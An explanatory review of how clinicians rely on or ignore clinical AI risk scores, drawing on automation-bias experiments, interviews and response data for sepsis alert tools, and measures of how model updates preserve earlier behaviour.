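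This experiment provides less evidence about mental models than it may seem to, because clinicians saw only three biased cases each and had little chance to work out that the model was failing on older patients in particular. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians can catch such an error one patient at a time, from the case itself and perhaps a heatmap, and found that they mostly couldn't.

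### When the output is a percentage

Unlike a diagnostic model, which gives something like a second opinion, a risk score gives a number about the future. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) came closest to testing a risk score, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessing ten historical patients. Participants saw each patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Depending on the condition, they also saw a percentage prediction that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations that marked the relevant data, both, or neither.

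Good performance meant high concern for the patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. These percentages are changes in a measure based on the concern ratings, not in the share of correct decisions. They suggest that badly misleading predictions hurt performance more than very good ones helped it.

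The annotations made little difference, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This is worrying for a hospital that relies on nurses to notice when a score and a patient's vital signs disagree, since these participants had both on the screen. It also suggests that the display is part of the problem. A less prominent number might have had less influence, but the experiment didn't test this.

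Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also gave risk estimates as percentages. Twenty radiology residents read 15 fictional breast imaging reports, each with the AI's estimated risk of malignancy and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases with a sensible estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one.

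Nearly all of that loss came from the less experienced half of the residents. The more experienced half did almost equally well with either version.

### Whether experience protects

Radiology experiments are the best for detecting an effect of expertise, because they can compare people at several levels of training on the same images. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a supposed AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table compares the results with those for the residents.

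| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

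Experience helped in both studies, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion wrong, while residents in their fourth or fifth year were hardly affected by misleading estimates. The most likely explanation is that the residents read a written description of the findings, so anyone who knew which findings suggest cancer could check the percentage against the text. The radiologists had to find the abnormality themselves, and a wrong suggestion could influence what they saw. The resident study was also small, with ten people in each group.

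The gap between the table's columns overstates the harm of wrong advice, because correct advice also raises the first column. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

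Expertise looks less protective against bad advice in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. The radiologists made fewer mistakes overall, but they performed 40% better when the advice was accurate than when it was inaccurate, similar to the 38% difference among the other doctors.

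Gaube and colleagues also classify individual doctors, calling them susceptible if both pieces of wrong advice led to a wrong diagnosis. This was true of 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others got both cases right. With only two misleading cases per doctor, luck would produce much the same split. If every radiologist had an even chance of getting each misleading case wrong, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. The split is therefore weak evidence that some doctors are more gullible than others, or that hospitals should train the gullible ones. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

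These studies probably overstate how useful expertise is for risk scores. An expert can check a claim about a tumour against the image, but nobody can see from looking at a patient whether she will return to hospital within 30 days. A senior doctor presumably estimates such risks better than a junior one, but with less certainty than a radiologist has about a visible mass. Deterioration scores are somewhere in between, because a patient who is about to get worse often looks unwell.

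### False alarms, misses and errors that are hard to see

A model can mislead clinicians with a false warning about a healthy patient or false reassurance about a sick one. Most of the evidence concerns false warnings. The aneurysm experiment tested these directly, and most of the harm in the study by Jabbour and colleagues came from clinicians diagnosing too much. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion to rate a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

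False reassurance matters more for the most dangerous kind of update, which would be one that makes a score stop flagging patients it used to catch. The results for early-stage residents give some idea of its effect. When a cancer came with a sensible estimate, they chose the right next step in 92% of responses, compared with 48% when the estimate was falsely low. For benign cases with a falsely high estimate, the fall was smaller, from 76% to 48%. However, each percentage is based on only about 25 responses, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of case in their statistical model.

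It's unclear how well this applies to a tool that only sends alerts. The residents saw an explicit low number next to a cancer, whereas a nurse whose patient triggers no alert sees nothing. She may find the absence of an alert less persuasive than a stated risk of 10%, but nothing prompts her to question it.

Wrong advice seems to do much more harm when clinicians can't easily see the error. In the chest X-ray study, it did the most damage where doctors are already known to overlook things, such as behind the heart and at the tips of the lungs. Good advice can be especially valuable in the same places. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs with an AI that was always right. In subtle cases, they ordered CT scans after the AI alert for about two-thirds of the collapses they had first missed. A physician who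 ignored advice about findings she couldn't see herself would lose this benefit, so it isn't obvious that clinicians should simply be more sceptical.

### Doubting advice and accepting it anyway

Hospitals often ask staff whether they trust a tool, but these experiments suggest that the answers are a poor guide to how staff use it. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, human experts wrote all of the advice. Half of the doctors were told that it came from an AI, and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses.

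In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and reliance for each case. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians judged 21 fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants decided whether to accept each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was correct and gained or lost ten points.

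On average, the clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). They gave these ratings before seeing the answer, so the wrong recommendations must have looked less convincing. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected or failed to answer 16% of the right ones. Overall, they made the correct choice 66% of the time.

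A clinician may accept advice she doubts because she trusts her own judgement even less. Her trust can also fall from high to moderate without falling far enough for her to override the advice. This fits the early-stage residents, whose median confidence in the AI's estimates dropped only from 4 to 3 out of 5 when the estimates were wrong. Among advanced residents it dropped from 5 to 1, and they seldom followed the wrong estimates.

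General opinions of AI may be even less informative than ratings of a particular recommendation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment with 105 physicians, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) expected the AI's labels to have more influence on physicians who considered it more reliable or had a more positive attitude to AI. They found no reliable evidence of either effect. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to rank answers from language models by how willing they would be to adopt them. The physicians preferred a model that showed its use of tools such as literature searches, but this result calls for similar caution because they never had to act on an answer.

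Clinicians do not always rely too much on models. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice but made little use of either, preferring their own judgement. They also cite Sivaraman and colleagues, who found that intensive care clinicians often adopted part of an AI's treatment advice and rejected the rest. An experiment that only lets clinicians accept or reject advice would not detect this partial use.

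### Sixty patients with feedback

Most of these studies test whether clinicians catch an error in the case before them. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues are closer to CAJA, because physicians saw many patients, learned each outcome right away and could have discovered that the AI was wrong in a consistent way.

Each physician treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, the labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

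Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 56% of the others. After 60 patients, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51.0 for the low-sensitivity group, so physicians still believed the drug worked better in the high-sensitivity group.

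They had partly created the evidence for this belief themselves. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would find that they seemed to confirm the AI's labels. To find the error, she would have to compare only the treated patients, and with about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, chance could easily produce a sizeable difference. It was therefore somewhat reasonable to keep believing the label, especially as the researchers hadn't said whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour may have been sensible deference.

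The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. Another 118 physicians treated patients who recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. They gave the drug to 78% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 37% of the others, so each physician had about 35 treated patients to compare with about 25 untreated ones. They still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the patients with the label and 47.2 for the others. They apparently paid attention to the treated patients who recovered, but too little to the untreated patients who also recovered.

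CAJA players learned rules at least as complex as this one, probably because their feedback was unambiguous, whereas a physician saw a recovery that the drug might or might not have caused. Users of a readmission score face the same ambiguity as the physicians, since extra support also affects who returns to hospital. If an update moved a group of patients into the wrong risk category, users might not notice even if they learned the patients' outcomes promptly.

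None of these studies compared patterned errors with random ones in the same task, so they don't show whether the CAJA result on that point holds for clinicians. Choudhury and colleagues chose where to put the wrong recommendations by position in the sequence, not by type of patient, so participants had no simple rule to learn. Participants didn't seem to get better at catching errors with feedback. They accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time and later ones 51% of the time, though the later cases may have been more deceptive.

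### Short sessions and unusual error rates

Clinicians in these experiments assessed at most a few dozen cases each, usually online, and their mistakes harmed no patients. The effect of these conditions on their behaviour is hard to predict. A clinician answering a survey may accept advice that she would check on a ward, where she could also examine the patient again or ask a colleague. But she would have less time on a ward. According to an editorial published with the study by Jabbour and colleagues, time pressure would probably make errors of this kind worse, as AuntMinnie reports.

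The error rates are also unrealistic. Advice was wrong or biased in a quarter of cases in the chest X-ray study and in about half in several others. Frequent errors should make people suspicious, so clinicians might be less careful with a real model that is wrong about one patient in fifty. But doctors who have learned to ignore an early warning score's many false alarms are unlikely to follow its alerts as readily as radiologists followed a credible diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians accepting wrong recommendations, and of clinicians dismissing alerts and losing trust sharply after seeing errors, even when a tool was performing as well as expected.

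The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong advice on a ward. The studies are better evidence that clinicians can't reliably catch a model's errors with medical knowledge alone, since this finding held across several professions and kinds of advice.

### Changing the model partway through

No clinicians in these studies learned to use one model and then received a different one. The mammography experiment came closest, because the supposed AI was right ten times in a row, to establish its credibility, and then wrong 30% of the time. To the radiologists, this would have looked much like an unannounced update that made a good tool worse, and most of them followed much of its wrong advice.

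But all the radiologists began with the same ten correct suggestions, so we can't tell whether the good start made them more trusting. Ten cases are also too few for anyone to learn that a model is reliable for one type of patient and unreliable for another. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, the first wrong recommendation similarly came after four right ones. Most participants did not accept it, so a short run of good advice does not always lead clinicians to trust bad advice.

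Improving a model can also cause problems. Choudhury and colleagues describe experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which people's trust in an automated system sometimes fell even as its reliability improved, and was hard to rebuild once they had used a bad version. If clinicians react the same way, they may keep ignoring a risk score after their hospital replaces a poor one with a good one.

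To test an update properly, researchers would have to let clinicians use one model long enough to learn where it fails, then give different groups replacements that were equally accurate but made different errors, as in CAJA. Recruitment would be a serious obstacle. Gaube and colleagues limited their study to eight X-rays because they doubted that enough physicians would finish a longer one.

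## What clinicians say and do with scores in daily use

Clinicians who use a score at work have long experience with it, which the participants in these experiments lacked. Researchers have studied this experience by interviewing clinicians and analysing their responses recorded by hospital software.

The best evidence concerns TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a machine-learning tool for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins University. When TREWS detects possible sepsis, an icon appears in the electronic record. A doctor can open the alert, see which measurements counted most, and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital. All of them preferred it to the hospital's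 previous rule-based alert, which appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria.

Most clinicians couldn't say how TREWS worked differently from the old alert, and they often put the improvement down to TREWS considering more measurements. TREWS had learned from past patients which combinations of measurements and history indicate risk, but some believed that it checked whether each measurement had crossed a set limit, as the old alert did. These gaps and errors did not stop anyone from using it. One physician thought it would be enough for clinicians to know that "this is a machine learning tool and it does data mining."

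Three other interview studies cover different tools. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes Sepsis Watch, a programme at Duke in which rapid response nurses monitor emergency patients remotely and phone the emergency physician about those at high risk. The study draws on interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, which began four months after the launch. Four of the 15 had helped to design the programme. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two American hospitals. These clinicians had worked for one to six months with CONCERN, a deterioration score shown as a green, yellow or red circle. The score relies largely on nurses' record-keeping, including what they write and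 how often they take vital signs, because nurses record more when a patient worries them.

In the most recent study, *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction*, Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, pharmacists and informaticians at three Australian hospitals about tools that predict which patients will be harmed by their medicines. The interviewers only described an example of such a tool, so the participants were saying what they expect to want from one.

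These are small groups of volunteers. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians in their study knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team and may have held back criticism.

### How expectations form on a ward

Users often begin by comparing a new score with whatever they had before. The TREWS users remembered an earlier alert that one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test. The Duke nurses had used the National Early Warning Score and overwhelmingly thought Sepsis Watch was more accurate. A new score can therefore start with a good reputation partly because the old tool had faults.

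Some clinicians then receive training. At Duke, nurses had extensive training in person, while physicians heard about the programme in faculty meetings and by email. Both groups learned how well the model performed overall and saw examples of patients whose sepsis it could have detected hours before the clinical diagnosis. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a Korean project in which staff learned how high scores relate to fatal outcomes. Clinicians trained in these ways have a reason to take a high score seriously, but learn little about which patients the model tends to miss. CONCERN was introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little chance to train staff in person, and some users were frustrated that they had received no training.

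Clinicians learn some of what to expect of a score from colleagues. Many TREWS users started using the system because a colleague or department head endorsed it. A physician using CONCERN said that a colleague's story of catching a deteriorating patient early would "pull like a lot of weight". Such stories are a biased sample, because clinicians are more likely to retell a dramatic catch than a quiet week in which the score was slightly wrong about several patients.

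When clinicians see a score for their own patient, they rarely know the outcome yet, so they compare the score with their own impression. Schwartz and colleagues found that this was the main way CONCERN users judged its accuracy. Users trusted the score more when it matched their impression and less when it didn't, although a mismatch lowered trust less among those who treated the score as one piece of information among many. One nurse had sometimes wondered why the score wasn't red for a patient she had been attending to all day, but this hadn't happened often enough for her to dismiss the score as "garbage".

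A Duke emergency physician recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch, and said many false positives were conditions such as flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Another had noticed that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures, which doctors request when they already suspect an infection. These beliefs about particular kinds of case resemble the rules that CAJA players learned, and are among the best evidence that clinicians try to work out where a model fails.

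Physicians may still be wrong about why they received no call. The Duke physicians did not monitor the scores themselves but received phone calls from nurses, who said they often waited for more information before calling. A patient who reached intensive care without a call may have had a high score that a nurse was still checking. The programme later stopped requiring calls about patients whom the physician was already treating or had clearly ruled out, so a missing call could then have another explanation even if the model had not changed.

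Repeated false alarms affect expectations more gradually. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of what health professionals say about sepsis, lists frequent false alarms and low perceived precision among their reasons for distrusting electronic warnings. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* quotes a nurse who would even silence a bedside monitor alarm without checking it if the same one had sounded continuously for days. Monitors sound far more often than most risk scores send alerts, so the effect is probably weaker for scores. But *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, which observed ward staff, found something similar with early warning scores. Nurses explained that they had not acted on abnormal observations because these were usual for the patient. That can be sound judgement about someone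 with a chronic illness, but it can also be a habit that leads nurses to miss a real change.

People in the same hospital can form quite different mental models of the same score. The Duke nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did. The programme's team had given the nurses figures on the programme's success, and one nurse had seen many patients arrive in the cardiac intensive care unit after Sepsis Watch flagged them in the emergency department. The physicians mostly saw the calls as interruptions, often about patients they were already worried about.

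### What the response data show

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed hospital records of how clinicians at five hospitals responded to the same tool over up to two years. Two of the researchers stood to earn money from licensing TREWS. The system flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits, and clinicians entered a judgement for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

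That response rate is high compared with those in earlier studies cited by Henry and colleagues, in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. These differences fit what clinicians say about false alarms. Albert Wu, one of the TREWS researchers, told the American Medical Association that most earlier systems had been wrong much more often than right, which undermined confidence. TREWS users still dismissed about 1.7 alerts for every one they confirmed, close to the two false alerts per true one that clinicians at St. Michael's had asked for.

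But the hospitals also differed in how they trained staff, displayed alerts and counted responses, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to false alarms. Within the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were only 6% less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received an unusually high number of alerts in the previous 24 hours. That number included both true and false alerts, and a busy day may have had more true cases. Nobody tested whether clinicians responded more slowly to an alert after they had just seen several false alarms.

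The table shows what else predicted a response. Both columns cover only patients who had sepsis by criteria the researchers later applied to the records, so a dismissal in the second column is probably a mistake. The figures are adjusted risk ratios, so 1.22 means the response was 22% more likely.

| Circumstance | Evaluating the alert within 3 hours | Dismissing the alert after evaluating it |
|---|---|---|
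| Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 | no clear difference |
| Patient had at most one of three typical signs of sepsis | no clear difference | 1.28 |
| Patient was more severely ill than most | no clear difference | 1.46 |
| Patient was over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
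| Alert came between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | no clear difference | 1.19 |

Clinicians with recent experience of TREWS were a third less likely to dismiss a true alert. They may have learned to use it better, or those who liked it may have kept using it while sceptics stopped. The analysis left out patients without sepsis, so it can't distinguish clinicians who relied on the alerts appropriately from those who confirmed every one. Henry and colleagues say they could not measure whether alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics.

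Many CONCERN users thought they would rely more on a score at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. But clinicians at the TREWS hospitals were about 20% more likely to dismiss a true alert in the evening or overnight than at other times. These findings may not conflict, since the tools and hospitals were different and a tired doctor might consult a score more but also reject it more. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians under pressure may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to evaluate it and complete the paperwork.

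Physicians in the TREWS interviews also insisted that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but did not sway them. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than for other patients with sepsis (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00), after adjustment for how ill they were. These data can't settle whether the physicians were right, because the alert may have changed the doctor's mind, or the sepsis may have been fairly obvious, so that the doctor both confirmed the alert and treated quickly. In the vignette experiments, clinicians followed biased predictions that contradicted the evidence in front of them, which gives some reason to doubt the physicians' account.

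### Why clinicians struggle to learn a score's errors at work

The first problem is that most clinicians see few cases. The 1,965 clinicians who used TREWS evaluated alerts for 28,243 patient visits, an average of about 14 per clinician over 11 months to two years, depending on the hospital. Emergency physicians presumably saw many more and ward doctors fewer. By comparison, CAJA players had 75 rounds before their model changed.

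Missed cases are rarer still. TREWS failed to flag 1,772 visits in which the patient had sepsis, or about one in 250 of the visits it did not flag. There were fewer misses than clinicians, so although several people may care for the same patient, a typical user could work for a year without seeing enough misses to notice a pattern. The two patients the Duke physician remembered are about as much evidence as one person is likely to collect, and their cases could easily have been unrelated.

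Clinicians also seldom find out when they were wrong to dismiss an alert. About one in eight of the TREWS alerts they dismissed, or only about one per clinician, concerned a patient whom the researchers later classified as having sepsis. Some of these dismissals were correct at the time, because the sepsis developed afterwards. Clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues said that seeing a dismissed alert turn out to be right, or evidence from a clinical trial, might convince them to act on an alert before symptoms were apparent. But an emergency physician will often have sent the patient to a ward, or gone home, before anyone makes the diagnosis. Several Duke physicians asked for feedback on cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. The student experiments suggest why such feedback matters, since an adviser's record made little difference to people who never saw the right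 answers.

Even someone who follows up the outcome will find it hard to interpret, because treatment may have changed it, just as the support programme can change whether a patient is readmitted. If a nurse acts on a red circle and the patient stays on the ward, a useful alert can look like a false alarm because staff responded to it.

It can be hard to tell whether a patient had sepsis, even afterwards. TREWS users confirmed sepsis in 10,644 patients, but only 5,388 of them met the researchers' criteria for it. The other half probably include some patients whom the clinicians misdiagnosed and some whose sepsis the criteria missed. Prompt treatment may also have kept a few from becoming ill enough to meet the criteria. Henry and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how to identify sepsis from records. A hospital that wanted to send its doctors a monthly report on their mistakes would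 first have to choose a definition, and that choice would affect which diagnoses counted as mistakes.

Because clinicians learn so little from outcomes, they judge a score against their own assessment of the patient. This is a poor test in the cases where the score could help most. If a model detects a decline before the doctor does, the doctor will see a stable patient and think the alert is mistaken. *Tempo* (2025) describes two sepsis alerts that a team introduced one after the other. The first mostly found patients whom staff were already monitoring or treating, so clinicians considered it redundant. The second predicted sepsis before it began. Clinicians liked it less and it changed care less often, possibly because the patients were stable when the alert came. The TREWS team dealt with this problem by delaying each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction that a doctor could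 verify. The delay probably helped clinicians trust the alerts, but it gave up some of the warning time that a predictive model could offer.

A nurse who thinks the CONCERN score is accurate because it matches her own concern may be comparing that concern with a number partly based on it. Some nurses had also changed how they documented care, or said they would, to make the score reflect their view of the patient. If many did this, the score would match nurses' views more often without necessarily predicting deterioration any better, and the records would no longer resemble those used to train the model.

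Whatever staff do learn about a score is easily lost. Residents rotate, nurses move between units, and a doctor covering at night may know neither the patients nor how the score tends to behave. The people Schwartz and colleagues interviewed had spent between six months and 35 years in their current profession. An experienced clinician may know that a tool overestimates risk in patients with chronic lung disease, but that helps the next doctor only if somebody passes it on, and the tool may have changed by then.

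Participants in the study by Lam and colleagues wanted software that lets clinicians override a score and say why. They saw frequent overrides as a sign that the tool might not fit clinical practice. Collecting overrides would pool the experience of many clinicians, most of whom see too few cases to notice a pattern. But an override records only that a clinician disagreed with the score, and the TREWS data show that clinicians are sometimes wrong. The hospital would need to check what happened to the patients whose scores were overridden before concluding that the model had failed.

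### Do clinicians need to understand the model?

Clinicians disagree about whether they need a risk score explained, partly according to how much they have used such a tool. In the Australian study, participants had not used the tool, and they considered it critical to know how a risk score is produced. CONCERN users also wanted explanations, both of the model in general and of individual predictions, though some who gave the score little weight were content without much detail. TREWS users, who had at least six months' experience, said that understanding the logic behind an alert wouldn't change their decisions. Experience may have made explanations seem less necessary, or TREWS users may have been able to do without them because the delayed alerts came with symptoms they could check.

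The TREWS results show that clinicians will use a model they don't understand, but they are much weaker evidence that clinicians use it well. Clinicians did not confirm the alert for 29% of the patients with sepsis whose alerts they evaluated, and the interviews didn't test whether clinicians who understood the model better made fewer of these mistakes.

Full transparency also doesn't guarantee that staff will use a score well, even one as simple as NEWS. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals detect deteriorating patients, cites a study in which staff miscalculated 18.9% of scores and responded inadequately in 25.9% of cases. Heavy workloads and unclear responsibilities can cause such failures even when staff understand the formula.

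Part of the disagreement comes from confusing knowledge of how a model works with knowledge of when it fails. The first means knowing what information the model uses and how it combines that information. The second means knowing which cases it gets wrong. A doctor could describe the training algorithm accurately and have no idea that the model misses a particular group of patients. Bansal's imagined doctor, who uses a model to predict readmissions, knows when to trust it without knowing why.

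Still, knowing something about how a model works, especially its inputs, helps people predict its failures. A physician using CONCERN recognised that one patient's yellow circle was misleading, because staff had been documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration. A nurse pointed out that records often lag behind events, which implies that CONCERN will be least reliable when a patient is getting worse quickly. An emergency physician said of TREWS, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." This kind of knowledge requires no statistics. The Royal College of Physicians' warning that NEWS2 barely registers rising oxygen needs is another example.

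Conversely, clinicians who misunderstand how a model works can misjudge when it fails. A doctor who believes that TREWS checks fixed limits will expect a clearly abnormal value with every alert, and may think the system has malfunctioned when there isn't one. The response data are consistent with this, since clinicians were 28% more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient lacked the typical signs. But clinicians look for those signs in any patient with suspected sepsis, so they might well have made the same mistake even if they had understood TREWS perfectly.

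Explanations of individual predictions are a less promising way to teach people when a model fails. TREWS marked the most important measurements with a star, but users rarely had time to explore such features. Many CONCERN users wanted to know which single factor had turned a patient's score red, but often no single factor had, because the model combines many small signals.

TREWS users said they had come to understand the system by watching how it behaved with different types of patient, which is how one would learn an error boundary. But the researchers who interviewed users of TREWS, Sepsis Watch and CONCERN did not compare users' beliefs about which patients the model got wrong with its actual errors. We know that clinicians form such beliefs, but not how accurate they are.

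Updating a score should also affect the two kinds of knowledge differently. If CONCERN's developers retrained it on the same inputs, a nurse would still be right that it can't use information nobody has written down. The Duke physician's observation about blood cultures is more likely to become outdated, because a retrained model might give those orders less weight. The physician would then expect a call that no longer came, and might take its absence as reassurance.

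## Measuring how much of the old model's behaviour an update preserves

Before a new model goes live, its developer would like to know how many beliefs like the Duke physician's will no longer be true. Asking clinicians what they expect of the old model would be slow, and their answers might be inaccurate. Researchers have therefore devised ways to measure how often the new model is still right on the cases the old one got right. These require only the two models and a set of past patients with known outcomes.

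### Compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues define two kinds of compatible update. A globally compatible update is right in every case where the old model was right. A locally compatible update only has to be right in cases where the old model was right and a particular user trusted it. A globally compatible update therefore suits every user, and the developer doesn't need to know when any of them trusts the model. Local compatibility is a weaker requirement, but the developer has to find out for which patients the user trusts the old model.

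Few real updates avoid new errors altogether, so Bansal and colleagues turn global compatibility into a score:

compatibility = (patients both models get right) ÷ (patients the old model gets right)

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, use the term backward trust compatibility for the share of patients the old model got right that the new model also gets right. It is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new model is wrong about every patient the old one got right.

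In the readmission example, suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old model is right about 950 of them, and its 50 errors are all on younger patients. The new model makes only 20 errors, all on elderly patients. Both models are right about the remaining 930, so the compatibility score is 930/950, or about 0.98.

This update would double the team's errors, even though it looks very safe and cuts the model's own errors by more than half. The doctor has learned to accept every prediction for elderly patients and to check those for younger ones, where she catches 80% of the errors. If she never overrides a correct prediction, the team's only errors are the model errors she misses, which are 10 of the old model's 50 and all 20 of the new model's.

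If the new model's 20 errors were instead on younger patients whom the old model had got right, compatibility would still be 930/950, but the doctor would catch 16 of the errors and the team would make 4 wrong decisions. Two updates with the same accuracy and compatibility can lead to 4 wrong decisions or 20, because the compatibility score counts every patient equally, however much the doctor relies on the model for that patient.

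The lowest possible score for these two models is 0.98. The new model makes only 20 errors, so it can be wrong on at most 20 of the 950 cases that the old model got right. All the errors in this example are new and the score is still 0.98, so Bansal and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the score will be 0 if all the new model's errors are new. When both models are very accurate, the score will be high whichever cases the new model gets wrong.

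To deal with this problem, Srivastava and colleagues add a second measure, backward error compatibility, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. In the readmission example it is 0/20, or 0, so the developer would know that every remaining error is one the doctor hasn't met before. But it would also be 0 if the 20 new errors were all on younger patients, so it doesn't show whether the errors are in cases where she would catch them.

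The simplest way to see where an update has introduced errors is to list the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and look for what they have in common. Srivastava and colleagues did this with a model that reads printed characters. They retrained it on a larger set of images in which they had swapped some labels between lookalikes, such as the letter o and the digit zero. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and compatibility was 0.89. But accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%, and zeros made up 19% of the newly wrong cases, more than any other character. A company using the model to catch fraudulent receipts from "G00gle" would have been much worse off. A hospital could sort its newly wrong patients by age, ward or diagnosis and ask the staff concerned whether they rely on the score for such patients.

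### What ordinary retraining preserves

Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility after simulated updates to models that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, a borrower would default, or a hospital patient would die. They trained each old model on 200 cases and each new one on 5,000, without using any information about the old model to train the new one. Compatibility was lowest for a logistic regression model of hospital mortality. The update raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility averaged only 0.40 over 500 runs, so the new model misclassified, on average, 60% of the patients whom the old one had classified correctly. For a small neural network on the same task, compatibility was 0.76.

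The figure of 0.40 is probably a poor guide to hospital updates. If the old model was right about 70% of patients, the new one would be right about 40% of those, or 28% of all patients, plus at most the other 30%. Its accuracy could be no higher than 58%, so the "better" model would be less accurate than the old one. The new model can be more accurate only if the old one was right about fewer than 62.5% of patients. Either the old model was very poor, which is plausible after training on 200 cases, or the cut-offs that turned risks into yes-or-no predictions did not suit both models. Either way, a hospital would be unlikely to deploy such a pair.

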